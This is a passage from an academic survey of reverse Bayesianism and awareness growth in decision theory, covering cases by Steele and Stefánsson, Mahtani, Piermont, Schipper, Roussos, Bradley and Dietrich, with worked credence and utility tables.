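| **After the call** | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Jill used to consider the Middle Ages 3.25 times as likely as the modern period, and now considers them 4.5 times as likely. Romanovskiy argues that she could not have recognised that she was taking the Middle Ages to be too short until she knew of the threefold division.

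In the other case, Jill must name the century in which two countries signed the Treaty of Rapallo. She thinks the seventeenth, eighteenth, nineteenth and twentieth centuries are equally likely. Her friend mentions that the League of Nations was founded in 1920 to promote international cooperation. Jill now divides the twentieth century into the years before and after 1920, guesses that the League led to more treaties, and raises her credence in the twentieth century. In the first case Jill keeps her method of setting credences and corrects the dates she applies it to, whereas here she changes the method by considering what causes treaties instead of how long each century is.

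Jill has not reasoned carelessly in either case, but her friend seems to have given her information as well as a new distinction. If Jill did not know when or why the League began, she has learned a relevant fact, which would explain why her odds changed. The threefold division of the Middle Ages may also be evidence that they were long. Romanovskiy's cases therefore can't be dismissed as sloppy reasoning, but they are open to the reply that Bradley prefers. The cinema owner case is harder to explain that way, because nobody tells the filmgoer anything.

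### Awareness first, inference afterwards

Bradley accepts that people who entertain new possibilities may end up with new odds on the old ones, and he cites Steele and Stefánsson's examples as cases in which they do. But he thinks we should model the change in two steps. The agent first extends her credences to the new possibilities, keeping the ratios between her old ones. The new possibilities may then prompt an inference or an enquiry that leads her to revise those ratios, but this revision happens "downstream" of the growth in awareness.

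We can describe the case of the cinema owner in this way without changing the result. The filmgoer first adds the distinction between easy and difficult dialogue, keeping even odds on the genre. Thinking about the owner then raises the filmgoer's credence in easy dialogue from 0.6 to 0.8. This change follows Jeffrey's rule, so the odds on a thriller given easy dialogue stay the same, as do the odds given difficult dialogue.

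| | After adding the distinction | After thinking about the owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Thriller, easy dialogue** | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| **Comedy, easy dialogue** | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| **Thriller, difficult dialogue** | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| **Comedy, difficult dialogue** | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| **All thrillers** | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Steele and Stefánsson consider this kind of reply and reject it as artificial. They see no motivation for dividing the change in two, and say that the second step would be an "odd, spontaneous learning event" that is hard to rationalise. The filmgoer, for example, observes nothing between the two columns and already knew about the owner before the first. The filmgoer also has no reason to hold a credence of 0.6 in easy dialogue, except that it is the only credence that would keep those odds at 1:1, given what the filmgoer thinks about dialogue and genre.

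Bradley can answer that the second step is an inference, which needs no new observation. People often see what follows from something they have known for years. The first column need not describe a moment in the filmgoer's life, since a theorist may separate two influences that act at the same time. Treating the second step as an inference also answers the charge that it is spontaneous, because the new distinction prompts it and the filmgoer's knowledge of the owner supports it. Bradley can also criticise the filmgoer who decides for no reason that dramas are always French, since no good inference supports that conclusion.

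But the criticism depends on an account of inference, and Bradley acknowledges that he has yet to show how pure awareness growth combines with inference and evidence. Romanovskiy doubts that a single account could cover both of Jill's changes of mind, and sees no need to wait for one. He proposes using reverse Bayesianism as a diagnostic tool instead. If an agent's new credences violate the rule, the agent framed the problem badly at the start and should set it up again. Jill can adopt her new credences about the historical periods immediately, but should find out more about the history of treaties before she settles on any credences about Rapallo. This is sensible advice, but the violation appears only after Jill has changed her mind, so she can't use the rule to determine whether she was right to change it.

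### Piermont's model of unforeseen evidence

Treating the change in two steps is easier to justify when the agent actually receives evidence. In Halpern and Piermont's *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), an agent who learns that an unfamiliar claim is true first becomes aware of the claim and then conditions on it. Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* develops the same idea for probabilities, under the name "extended Bayesianism".

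In his example, a patient could have disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The doctor calls to say that disease C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that the tests have ruled out C2. The patient can't conditionalise on this news, because he had no credence in C2. But he can first extend his credences to the two variants, perhaps giving each 1/8, and then conditionalise.

| | A | B | C1 | C2 |
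|---|---|---|---|---|
| **After extending** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| **After conditionalising** | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0 |

An agent satisfies extended Bayesianism if some extension of the old credences would produce the new ones in this way. The agent need never have held the intermediate credences. Disease A is still twice as likely as B, because the news ruled out no part of either. The odds on A against C have risen from 2:1 to 4:1. With a different division of C they could have risen by more or less, but they could not have fallen. In general, the ratio between the credences in two old events can change only if the evidence rules out part of one of them, and an event that the evidence leaves intact can't become less likely relative to any other.

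Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the agent rules nothing out. Piermont points out that an agent may have learned other information by the time anyone asks for their credences. An agent who follows reverse Bayesianism could then appear to violate it, which is the kind of explanation Bradley needs.

The trouble comes when the agent discovers a new dimension, as the filmgoer does. Suppose someone tells the filmgoer that the dialogue is easy. This rules out part of "thriller" and part of "comedy", so neither is intact. If the filmgoer began with even odds, the new odds on a thriller are the intermediate-stage credence that a thriller would have easy dialogue, divided by the credence that a comedy would. In the first column of the cinema table these credences are 0.84 and 0.36, which gives odds of 7:3. But the filmgoer had no earlier opinion about either, so the credences could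 equally be 0.1 and 0.9, which would give odds of 1:9. Piermont proves that in cases like this extended Bayesianism constrains the old propositions in only one way, by requiring that any with probability zero keep it.

Piermont regards this freedom as appropriate and compares such discoveries to paradigm shifts. It helps Bradley defend reverse Bayesianism, since a second step can reconcile the rule with Steele and Stefánsson's verdict about the cinema owner, but such a step could also reconcile it with almost any other verdict. Unless we have independent grounds for saying what the agent inferred or learned, we can't tell from the agent's final credences whether the first step obeyed the rule.

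Piermont also doubts that awareness and information can always be separated. In one of his examples, you are playing cards with someone whose moves make no sense under the rules as you understand them, so you think your opponent is irrational. You then discover that the game has two variants. You learn nothing about the rules of either, but you now think it more likely that your opponent is playing sensibly by the other variant's rules. Here the mere existence of a possibility seems to be evidence about something you had already considered, as Steele and Stefánsson maintain.

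### Schipper's agent who doubts her prior

Reverse Bayesianism also assumes that the agent should keep her old odds. Schipper questions this in an October 2025 note. The agent based her old credences on a picture of the world that has turned out to be incomplete, and he sees no obvious reason for her to keep trusting them. He thinks the rule suits ordinary discoveries better than "transformative" ones, a term he takes from the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on experiences that change a person profoundly.

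In the earlier example, Schipper's agent favoured even odds on A but switched to two to one when her awareness grew, because she had divided her confidence in the even odds among many extensions. An agent who was certain of her prior at the start would follow reverse Bayesianism.

But very high confidence does not prevent the switch. Suppose an agent is 99 percent confident in even odds and can think of 100 ways to extend them, but only one way to extend the other prior. If she divides her confidence equally, each extension of even odds gets 0.99 percent, while the other prior's single extension gets the full 1 percent, so she switches. The same can happen for any whole number n greater than two, because a confidence of 1 − 1/n divided equally among n extensions gives each less than the 1/n that the other prior's single extension has.

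Schipper adapts this procedure from a model by the economist Pietro Ortoleva, in which an agent reconsiders her prior when something happens that she thought very unlikely. Schipper's agent may do so after merely having a new idea, without observing anything. This removes the need for the separate learning event that Steele and Stefánsson objected to in the two-step reply. It also shows that an agent can apply reverse Bayesianism to each of her priors, and to her confidence in them, and still end up with different odds.

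However, the model does not explain why the filmgoer should favour thrillers. Schipper's agent switches because she can think of many ways to extend one prior and only one way to extend the other. If the numbers were reversed, she would keep her original odds. The filmgoer changes the odds because of what easy dialogue and a simple-minded owner suggest about the film, not because of the number of extensions. To capture that, Schipper would have to let the new distinction directly affect the agent's confidence in her old priors, but in his model her confidence in each one, summed over its extensions, never changes.

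## Which new proposition stands for an old one

In Steele and Stefánsson's cases, an agent has good reason to break reverse Bayesianism. Anna Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* raises a more basic problem, with two cases in which an agent can follow the rule only by giving the new possibility a credence of zero. In both cases, the agent takes two descriptions to pick out a single possibility, then discovers that they pick out different ones.

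### The other tenant

You are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower and try to work out who it is. Let Landlord, Bob and Tenant be the propositions that the singer is the landlord, that the singer is Bob, and that the singer is a tenant. You haven't thought of any tenant except Bob, so Bob and Tenant are true in exactly the same possibilities you are aware of. Your credence in each of the three propositions is 0.5.

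Then it occurs to you that a second tenant might live in the flat and might be the singer. Call this possibility Other. Reverse Bayesianism leaves no room for it:

1. You had the same credence in Tenant as in Bob, so the ratio between them was 1.
2. The rule preserves that ratio, so P+(Tenant) = P+(Bob).
3. Bob and Other are incompatible, and together they cover every way for Tenant to be true, so P+(Tenant) = P+(Bob) + P+(Other).
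4. Therefore P+(Other) = 0.

Steele and Stefánsson apply the rule only to incompatible propositions. Bob and Tenant are compatible, so this blocks the second step. But two other pairs lead to the same result:

1. Landlord and Tenant are incompatible and had equal credences, so P+(Landlord) = P+(Tenant). One of them must be true, so each has a credence of 0.5.
2. Landlord and Bob are also incompatible and had equal credences, so P+(Bob) = P+(Landlord) = 0.5.
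3. Therefore P+(Other) = P+(Tenant) − P+(Bob) = 0.

A defender of the rule could say that the credence in Other starts at zero and rises in a second step. Mahtani replies that the second step couldn't be conditionalisation, which never raises a credence from zero.

We also can't avoid the problem by treating refinement and expansion separately. The thought of a second tenant refines Tenant if you divide the possibilities into Landlord and Tenant, but it adds a third possibility if you divide them into Landlord and Bob. Steele and Stefánsson would model a mixed case as one kind of growth followed by the other, but here a single thought does both. Mahtani expects such cases to be extremely common, because we often know of only one way something could be true and later discover others.

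### The other tails

Steele and Stefánsson also restrict the rule to pairs of propositions for which the growth in awareness is evidentially irrelevant. A pair meets this condition if, for example, both propositions are incompatible with the new possibility. Landlord and Bob are both incompatible with Other, so the rule requires you to keep considering them equally likely. Landlord and Tenant don't meet the condition, because Other rules out Landlord and guarantees Tenant, so you may change the ratio of their probabilities.

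If you give Other a credence of 0.2, for example, your credences in Landlord and Bob fall to 0.4 each and your credence in Tenant rises to 0.6. This seems right, because you now think there may be two tenants who could be singing, while there is still only one landlord.

In Mahtani's second case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You think the tails side of these coins always shows a lion, so you have a credence of 0.5 in each of Heads, Tails, and Lion (the proposition that the coin will land showing a lion). You then become aware that some ten-pence coins have Stonehenge on the tails side.

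This case has the same form as the first, with Heads in place of Landlord, Tails in place of Tenant, Lion in place of Bob, and Stonehenge in place of Other. The unrestricted rule again gives the new possibility a credence of zero. The restricted rule again requires you to keep equal credences in Heads and Lion, the two propositions incompatible with the new possibility. If you give Stonehenge a credence of 0.2, you must have a credence of 0.4 in Heads and 0.6 in Tails. But you know that the coin is fair, and the picture on one side has no effect on how it lands.

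| | Landlord or Heads | Bob or Lion | Other or Stonehenge | Tenant or Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before, in both cases** | 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 0.5 |
| **Restricted rule, in both cases** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Reasonable for the singer** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Reasonable for the coin** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction will give the right answer in both cases. In the singer case you should preserve the ratio between your credences in Landlord and Bob, and in the coin case the ratio between your credences in Heads and Tails. But the old credences and the logical relations between the propositions were the same in both cases, so a rule that depends only on these has to treat the cases alike.

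### The general inconsistency

Bradley accepts that this objection is "completely sound" and shows how general it is. Suppose an agent divides the possibilities into L and R, with a positive credence in each. It then becomes aware of M, which is incompatible with both. The rule, applied to L and R, requires

P+(L) / P+(R) = P(L) / P(R).

But the agent could also describe its old possibilities as L and not-L. The rule, applied to this pair, requires

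P+(L) / P+(not-L) = P(L) / P(not-L).

Before awareness grew, R and not-L were equivalent, so P(R) = P(not-L). The right-hand sides of the two equations are therefore equal, so P+(R) = P+(not-L). But not-L now covers both R and M, so P+(not-L) = P+(R) + P+(M), and P+(M) must be zero.

The same argument applies to any expansion. Steele and Stefánsson's restriction to basic propositions blocks this version, since "not-L" isn't basic. But it can't block Mahtani's version, because "the singer is a tenant" is basic, and it was equivalent to "the singer is not the landlord" while you had thought of only two people.

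### Choosing an embedding first

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates awareness growth into two stages. In the first, awareness revision, the agent settles which propositions it now distinguishes and which of them correspond to the old ones. In the second, belief extension, it extends its credences to the new propositions. Reverse Bayesianism belongs to the second stage, and Roussos argues that we can't even define it properly until we have an account of the first. (Bradley's reply to the cinema owner case also divides the change in two, but there the extra step comes after the rule.)

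Bradley had already adopted the central idea from a 2020 manuscript by Roussos. An embedding maps each proposition in the old algebra to one in the new algebra. Bradley compares two embeddings of an old algebra with the basic possibilities L and R into a new one with l, m and r.

| Old proposition | Extension map | Refinement map |
|---|---|---|
| **L** | l | l |
| **R** | r | m or r |
| **L or R (the old tautology)** | l or r | l or m or r |
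| **L and R (the old contradiction)** | the new contradiction | the new contradiction |

For an embedding h, the rule becomes

P(A) / P(B) = P+(h(A)) / P+(h(B)) for all old propositions A and B with positive credence.

Romanovskiy proves that this is equivalent to Awareness Rigidity in the form P+(h(A) | h(T)) = P(A), where T is the tautology of the old algebra. In the larger algebra, the old tautology T* is h(T), so it also depends on the embedding.

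Suppose that P(L) = p and that the agent gives the new possibility m a credence of n. The extension map requires

P+(l) = p(1 − n) and P+(r) = (1 − p)(1 − n),

so l and r both shrink in proportion to make room for m. The refinement map requires

P+(l) = p and P+(r) = 1 − p − n,

so m takes all its credence from r, and n can be at most 1 − p. With p = 0.5 and n = 0.2, the extension map gives credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for l, r and m, which are the reasonable ones for the singer. The refinement map gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which are the reasonable ones for the coin. Bradley finds it intuitive to treat the first case as an extension and the second as a refinement.

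Each map gives consistent results when we use it alone. The contradiction arose because we used both at once, taking r as the counterpart of R in one equation and "m or r" in the other. In the old algebra, Bob and Tenant were two names for one proposition, and an embedding can give that proposition only one counterpart. If the counterpart is Bob, then "the singer is a tenant" is a new proposition, and the rule doesn't fix your credence in it until you have a credence in Other.

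An embedding must preserve "and" and "or", but Romanovskiy points out that it need not preserve "not" or map the old tautology to the new one. For example, the extension map sends the old proposition "not Landlord" to "Bob", but the new negation of "Landlord" is "Bob or Other". The equation for L and not-L therefore does not apply to the new negation.

### Too many maps

These conditions allow twelve embeddings of Bradley's smaller algebra in the larger one, even if the old contradiction has to become the new one and different old propositions need different successors. One of Romanovskiy's examples, applied to the coin, maps Heads to "Heads or Lion" and Tails to Stonehenge. The definition of an embedding permits this, and the rule would then require a credence of 0.5 in Stonehenge.

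Romanovskiy suggests some sensible constraints. When a proposition breaks up into finer ones, its successor should be the disjunction of all the pieces, and the tautology should remain the tautology. A proposition that doesn't break up should map to its closest counterpart. This excludes the absurd map for the coin. But to apply the constraints we need to know which propositions have broken up, and in Mahtani's cases that is what we're trying to find out. "Tenant" and "Bob" used to be the same proposition, but "Tenant" has broken up into Bob and Other, while "Bob" has not.

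Meaning doesn't settle which new proposition stands for an old one. If an old proposition keeps the ordinary meaning of its words, Tenant becomes "Bob or Other" and Tails becomes "Lion or Stonehenge". But Bob and Lion also keep their ordinary meanings, so each old proposition still has two candidate successors. If an old proposition instead keeps only the possibilities that the agent originally had in mind, we get the extension map in both cases, which is wrong for the coin. The earlier statement of Bradley's rule for desires used this second convention, which works for dramas but can't be right in general.

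Another proposal is to treat all awareness growth as refinement. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism already entails such a view. The old tautology then always maps to the new tautology, which rules out many of the maps. But we still have to decide which old proposition the new possibility refines. If you already had some credence in "someone else is singing", Other could refine that proposition instead of Tenant, and your credences in Landlord and Bob would both stay the same.

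A similar choice arises in the logical model of *Dynamic Awareness*, where the states that an agent considers possible can contain "shadow propositions", which stand in for things the agent is unaware of. A "replacement scheme" pairs each newly noticed proposition with a different shadow proposition. If a state contains three shadow propositions and the agent has noticed only one new proposition, it could be paired with any of the three, so the agent must decide how to interpret it and divides the state's probability among the possible results. The agent rules out any state with too few shadow propositions to pair with the new ones. A replacement scheme maps new propositions to old placeholders, whereas an embedding maps old propositions to new ones.

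### What could justify one map over another

Roussos's model also lets the agent choose the embedding, but he proposes that agents should identify old propositions with new ones conservatively, to preserve any earlier reasoning about the structure of their awareness that the discovery has not disturbed. He works this out only for a special case and calls the proposal partial.

The norm gives a plausible result for the coin. You had reasoned that the coin has two sides and must land on one of them. The existence of Stonehenge coins leaves that reasoning intact and affects only your further assumption that tails means a lion. So "Lion or Stonehenge" should stand for the old proposition Tails.

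The other case is harder because you had also reasoned that the singer must be either the landlord or a tenant, and this is still true after you think of Other. If we choose a map only by which ways of dividing up the possibilities survive, we get the refinement map in both cases. To get the extension map for the singer, we need to consider why you had the credences you did.

In the singer case, you judged how well the sound fitted the landlord and how well it fitted Bob. Your credence in Tenant was 0.5 only because your credence in Bob was 0.5. In the coin case, your credence in Tails was 0.5 because the coin was fair, and your credence in Lion was 0.5 only because you thought that tails always showed a lion. This suggests that the successor of an old proposition should be the one that the agent's reasons originally supported directly. This principle fits Bradley's view that a new possibility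 doesn't change the balance of reasons among the old ones.

We can test it by changing only the reasons. Suppose you can't make out the voice at all, but you have seen a notice in the hall that reserves the shower for the landlord on half of all mornings and for tenants on the other half. You start with the same credences and then think of a second tenant. Now Landlord should stay at 0.5 and Other should take its credence from Bob, as the refinement map requires. The possibilities, the words and the discovery are the same as in Mahtani's version, so none of these can determine the right map.

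One drawback of choosing a map this way is that once we know an agent's reasons well enough to choose, we may be able to work out the new credences without the map. For example, knowing that the coin is fair is enough to give Heads a credence of 0.5, whatever we decide about the successor of Tails.

An agent's reasons can also be mixed. If you had relied partly on the voice and partly on the notice, you might reasonably end up with credences of 0.45 in Landlord, 0.35 in Bob and 0.2 in Other. The extension map requires equal credences in Landlord and Bob, and the refinement map requires the credence in Landlord to stay at 0.5. A defender could apply one of the maps and then add an inference to explain the difference, but the choice of map would look arbitrary.

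Choosing an embedding doesn't help with every counterexample. It doesn't help with the cinema owner, for instance, because "thriller" has an obvious successor. Bradley acknowledges that reverse Bayesianism needs "a more substantial account" of the grounds for choosing an embedding. Until we have one, we can often make the rule fit an agent's new credences by choosing the embedding afterwards.

### Attitudes to possibilities one has not considered

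Mahtani instead proposes that you already had dispositional attitudes to Other and Stonehenge before you were aware of them. In both cases you had the same credences in everything you were consciously considering, so she concludes that something else must explain why your credences should change differently.

She supports this with an example about surprise. Suppose you are running the kitchen tap while wondering whether the singer in the shower is the landlord or Bob. The shower cuts out, and the singer shouts a complaint to the landlord on behalf of himself and Bob, as tenants. You realise that there is another tenant. If this is your first visit and the place looks like shared accommodation, you will be only mildly surprised. If you are an old friend who has often stayed in this small flat, and nobody has ever mentioned another tenant, you will be astonished. You had not thought of Other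 in either version. Mahtani argues that if you had no attitude to it at all, the difference in your surprise would have no psychological explanation.

She then suggests that ordinary conditionalisation might explain the changes in credence without an embedding, at least when new evidence prompts the new thought. Perhaps something in the tone of the singing makes you think of a second tenant. Your earlier credence in Tenant given that tone was presumably higher than your overall credence in Tenant, so your credence in Tenant rises. Perhaps you think of Stonehenge because you see another coin that shows it. Your earlier credence in Tails given that you would see such a coin was presumably still 0.5, so your credence in Tails doesn't change.

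If you had credences in the new possibilities all along, the figures of 0.5 must have been an incomplete description of your credences, because they add up to 1 and leave nothing for those possibilities. For the singer, you might have had credences of 0.4 in Landlord, 0.4 in Bob and 0.2 in Other. Someone who ignored Other and scaled up the rest would get 0.5 and 0.5. For the coin, your credences might have been 0.5 in Heads, 0.3 in Lion and 0.2 in Stonehenge. Ignoring Stonehenge and scaling up would give 0.625 in Heads and 0.375 in Lion. To get a credence of 0.5 in Lion, you have to start with 0.5 in Tails and overlook the fact that some tails aren't lions. So Mahtani's view can explain why two agents who seem to have the same credences should respond differently.

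Bradley agrees that solving the problem requires more information than reverse Bayesianism uses, but he denies that dispositions can supply it. He uses his quetzal example to argue that someone can be disposed to bet on a claim without having an opinion about it. In his view, betting dispositions indicate credences only when someone can rationally assess what a bet is worth, and people can't do this for things they have never heard of. He expects other dispositional accounts to fail for much the same reason.

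The quetzal example works against the claim that any betting disposition amounts to a credence, but it doesn't explain the old friend's astonishment. The friend's disposition to be surprised is rational, since years of visits are good evidence that nobody else lives there. Bradley could say that the friend had this evidence but no opinion about Other, and formed one quickly when the question came up. That would also explain the surprise, and it would fit Bradley's four layers of awareness, in which people can easily form views about some possibilities they have never considered.

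Mahtani's account also has gaps that she acknowledges. In her original story, the thought of the second tenant simply occurs to you, so you have no new evidence to conditionalise on. She regards this as a general problem for Bayesians, because people can change their minds just by thinking. For example, a philosopher may consider three propositions for some time before she sees how they are related and changes her credences in them. Mahtani also doesn't extend her account to radically new concepts or transformative experiences. An agent who acquires such a concept may have no earlier attitude to rely on, and would still need a way to match old propositions to new ones.

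### What the choice implies for desires

The rule for desires from Bradley's framework depends on the embedding in the same way. With h written in, it becomes

V+(h(A)) = V(A) + V+(h(T)).

Under the refinement map, the new proposition that stands for an old one has the same value as the old one, while under the extension map all the old values change by the same amount.

Suppose you are waiting for the shower and hope that Bob is in it, so you assign a desirability of 2 to Bob and −2 to Landlord. You then think of another tenant, give Other a credence of 0.2, and judge that finding a stranger there would be 6 units less desirable than finding Bob.

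| | Before | After, with the extension map | After, with the refinement map |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Landlord** | −2 | −1.2 | −2 |
| **Bob** | 2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| **Other** | none | −3.2 | −1.6 |
| **Tenant** | 2 | 0.8 | 2 |

With the extension map, Bob is still better than Landlord by 4, and Tenant becomes less attractive because it might mean a stranger. With the refinement map, the value of Tenant has to stay at 2. A stranger would lower the average, so Bob has to become more desirable to compensate, and is now better than Landlord by 6.4. But the possibility of a stranger gives you no reason to care more about whether the singer is Bob or the landlord. The choice of map also affects whether you would rather find a stranger or the landlord, although your comparison of the stranger with Bob is the same in both columns.

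So the extension map suits both your credences and your desires about the singer, but one map may not always suit both. Suppose you have bet on tails, with a desirability of 2 for Tails and −2 for Heads. You then learn about the Stonehenge coins, and realise that you would enjoy seeing Stonehenge come up, which makes it better than a lion by 5. Your credences should follow the refinement map, with 0.5 in Heads, 0.3 in Lion and 0.2 in Stonehenge. If your desires follow it too, Tails stays at 2, so Lion must be 0 and Stonehenge 5. Lion is then better than Heads by only 2, down from 4, even though you would win the same bet and see the same lion you had expected.

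If you had always pictured a lion when you thought of tails, you might prefer to keep Lion worth 4 more than Heads. The values would then be −3 for Heads, 1 for Lion and 6 for Stonehenge, which makes Tails worth 3. This seems at least as reasonable, but it treats "Lion or Stonehenge" as the successor of Tails for belief and Lion alone as its successor for desire. A rule that uses a single embedding for both attitudes doesn't allow that.

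## New distinctions that change what an agent wants

Suppose a filmgoer values a thriller at 4 and a comedy at −2, and one unit is what a euro is worth to the filmgoer. The filmgoer would therefore pay up to 6 euros extra to see a thriller instead of a comedy. It then occurs to the filmgoer that the language in a foreign thriller may be easy or hard to follow. (The comedies are silent films, so the question doesn't arise for them.) The filmgoer expects easy language with a probability of ¾, and values an easy thriller at 5 and a hard one at −6. The average is

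¾ × 5 + ¼ × (−6) = 2.25,

so the gap between a thriller and a comedy falls from 6 to 4.25. If the thriller costs 5 euros more, the filmgoer would have bought that ticket before, but now chooses the comedy.

Bradley's extension rule for desires forbids this, because it requires the values of the finer outcomes to average 4. (In Jeffrey's framework the tautology must also be worth zero, which would raise the new values of both genres by about 0.58, but the gap would still be 4.25.)

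### Why the value of a thriller fell

It may be that only the filmgoer's credences have changed. If the filmgoer already valued easy thrillers at 5 and hard ones at −6, and tacitly assumed that 10 in 11 thrillers were easy, they would have valued a thriller at 4. When they think about the question and lower that estimate to ¾, the value falls to 2.25, although they want the same things as before.

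The filmgoer may instead have come to care about something new. Perhaps they used to enjoy foreign films without following every line, and would have been just as happy with a thriller that was hard to follow as with an easy one. Once they notice how much they are missing, it spoils the evening.

The old value of 4 may also have rested on an unstated assumption that the filmgoer would be able to follow the thriller. If nothing else had changed, an easy thriller would still be worth 4, and the average would be ¾ × 4 + ¼ × (−6) = 1.5. The remaining 0.75 comes from valuing an easy thriller at 5 instead of 4, perhaps because following the plot is more satisfying when you know you might not have managed it.

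The filmgoer's past evenings can help distinguish these explanations. If they struggled through a hard thriller last year and hated it, their tastes haven't changed, and the 4 was either a poor estimate or the value of something narrower. If they enjoyed it then and wouldn't now, their tastes have changed.

Bradley can accept a fall that comes from new credences, because he treats inference as a separate step after the growth in awareness. He could also treat a change of taste as a separate event, even though the new distinction prompted it. The unstated assumption is harder for him to accommodate. A filmgoer who kept the value of 4 would be applying the value of thrillers they can follow to thrillers in general, without a reason to do so. Bradley's own principle of Conservatism, that we should not revise an attitude without a reason, would favour keeping the value of an easy thriller at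 4 and letting the average for thrillers in general fall.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson treat stable values as something to hope for. Their example is planners who prepare for an uncertain future by mapping out a few broad scenarios. These planners would like the values of their coarse outcomes to stay the same under any later refinement, because then their limited awareness would not distort the choice. But the refinement may have more dramatic effects than they predicted.

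### Dietrich's theorem

Savage's theory requires outcomes to include everything the agent cares about, and the filmgoer's outcomes did not. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) generalises the theory to agents whose outcomes and states can both change. In each context, the agent has a list of outcomes, a list of states, and a ranking of acts. A context can be a moment in the agent's life or a way of presenting the decision. Each outcome on the agent's list stands for a set of fully detailed outcomes, but only the theorist needs to know about these.

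An agent can leave out outcomes or describe them too coarsely, just as it can with states. Someone choosing a dish, for example, describes the outcomes too coarsely if they forget to ask how salty it will be. Karni and Vierø's model lets an agent add consequences but not divide them, so it can't represent the filmgoer dividing the thriller into more specific outcomes.

Dietrich assumes that any list of outcomes the agent might have can occur together with any list of states. He then proposes six axioms:

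- Ordering: in every context, the agent's ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
- Sure-thing principle: the agent's preference between two acts depends only on their outcomes in the states where they differ. This holds across contexts too, so it makes no difference if she divides up the other states in a new way.
- State independence: the agent ranks outcomes in the same way given any event that is not null.
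- Comparative probability: if the agent would rather bet on one event than on another, she still prefers that bet when the prizes change, even if her list of outcomes has changed in the meantime.
- Non-triviality: in every context, she prefers some act to another.
- Small events: if she prefers one act to another, she could divide the world into events so improbable that changing the outcome of either act in any one of them would not reverse her preference.

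With a single context, these axioms are equivalent to Savage's. Savage's version of the last axiom requires the agent to distinguish infinitely many states. Dietrich requires only that she could come to distinguish enough of them without changing her other preferences. For example, thinking of three rolls of a die would let her divide the world into 216 improbable events.

Dietrich proves that an agent satisfies the axioms if and only if she maximises expected utility in every context and her attitudes change according to three rules. Let U and P be her utilities and probabilities in one context, and U+ and P+ those in another.

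- R1: there are numbers a > 0 and b such that U+(x) = aU(x) + b for every outcome x that is on both lists.
- R2: P+ is proportional to P on the events that consist of states on both lists.
- R3: some events, described in full detail, have the same probability in every context, and there are enough of them to divide the world into events as improbable as we like.

R2 is a version of reverse Bayesianism. R3 covers things like coin tosses, whose probabilities should not depend on what else the agent has thought of.

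The case of two contexts with the same states shows where R1 comes from. By the sure-thing principle, the agent's preferences between acts whose outcomes are all on both lists are the same in both contexts. On those outcomes, U and U+ can therefore differ only in their zero point and unit.

### What the utility rule covers

R1 applies only to an outcome that the agent conceives of in the same way in both contexts. When she divides an outcome into parts, the original outcome is no longer on her list, and R1 does not connect its old utility with the utilities of the parts.

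Suppose the filmgoer's list also includes a concert film, worth 2, and a cancelled screening, worth −10. The filmgoer is indifferent between a comedy and a gamble with a ⅔ chance of a concert film and a ⅓ chance of a cancelled screening, since ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × (−10) = −2. R1 requires the filmgoer to remain indifferent after the thriller divides. The table keeps the same zero and unit throughout to make the comparison easier.

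| | Before | Allowed | Also allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concert film** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Comedy** | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| **Cancelled screening** | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Thriller** | 4 | none | none | none |
| **Easy thriller** | none | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| **Hard thriller** | none | −6 | −3 | −6 |

The "Allowed" column lists the filmgoer's new values. To evaluate a ticket for the thriller, the filmgoer also needs states that determine whether the language is easy. If these states have probabilities of ¾ and ¼, the ticket has an expected utility of 2.25. So a filmgoer who breaks Bradley's rule can satisfy all of Dietrich's axioms.

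In the "Also allowed" column, a thriller used to be the best outcome, but now even an easy thriller is worse than a concert film. Dietrich points out that the opposite can also happen, when an agent merges two outcomes into one that is better than either was. He calls this a dynamic dominance violation and explains that the agent no longer has the separate cases in mind.

R2 allows the same freedom for probabilities. In Dietrich's example, someone thinks war between two countries is likely. They then realise that one country would have to attack the other, and they consider each attack unlikely. In Karni and Vierø's model, the probabilities of the two attacks would have to add up to the old probability of war. R2 doesn't require this, because "war" is no longer a state on the list.

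An agent who scores outcomes only by rank can break R1, as in another of Dietrich's examples. Suppose the filmgoer gives the worst outcome a utility of 1, the next worst 2, and so on. At first a cancelled screening gets 1, a comedy 2, a concert film 3, and a thriller 4. When the filmgoer ranks the hard thriller just above a cancelled screening, a comedy moves up to 3 and a concert film to 4. A comedy used to be halfway between a cancelled screening and a concert film, and is now two thirds of the way up only because the filmgoer thought of another bad outcome.

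R1 seems right to exclude that, but it also excludes changes that are easier to defend. Noticing how much language matters might make the filmgoer value silent films more than before, relative to concert films. A defender of R1 could reply that the silent comedy has become a different outcome, a comedy with no language to struggle with. But if every new concern creates new outcomes, R1 has nothing left to constrain. It also has nothing to constrain when a distinction really does divide every outcome, as the difficulty of the dialogue did in the original cinema table. Steele and Stefánsson also suggest that agents sometimes replace outdated concepts altogether, as in a scientific revolution, and then few old outcomes may survive.

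### Are the utilities really fixed?

Dietrich says his result differs from Karni and Vierø's because his agent must revise utilities as well as probabilities. For any two contexts, however, this difference is only a matter of scale, because we can choose the zero and unit of U+ so that every outcome on both lists keeps its utility, as Karni and Vierø do for old consequences.

With three contexts, this may be impossible. Suppose someone comparing raffle prizes thinks of only two kinds at a time. Each kind comes in a good and a poor version, and the table shows the difference in utility between the two versions.

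| Prizes in view | Dinners | Theatre seats | Holidays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dinners and seats** | 1 | 1 | none |
| **Seats and holidays** | none | 1 | 1 |
| **Holidays and dinners** | 2 | none | 1 |

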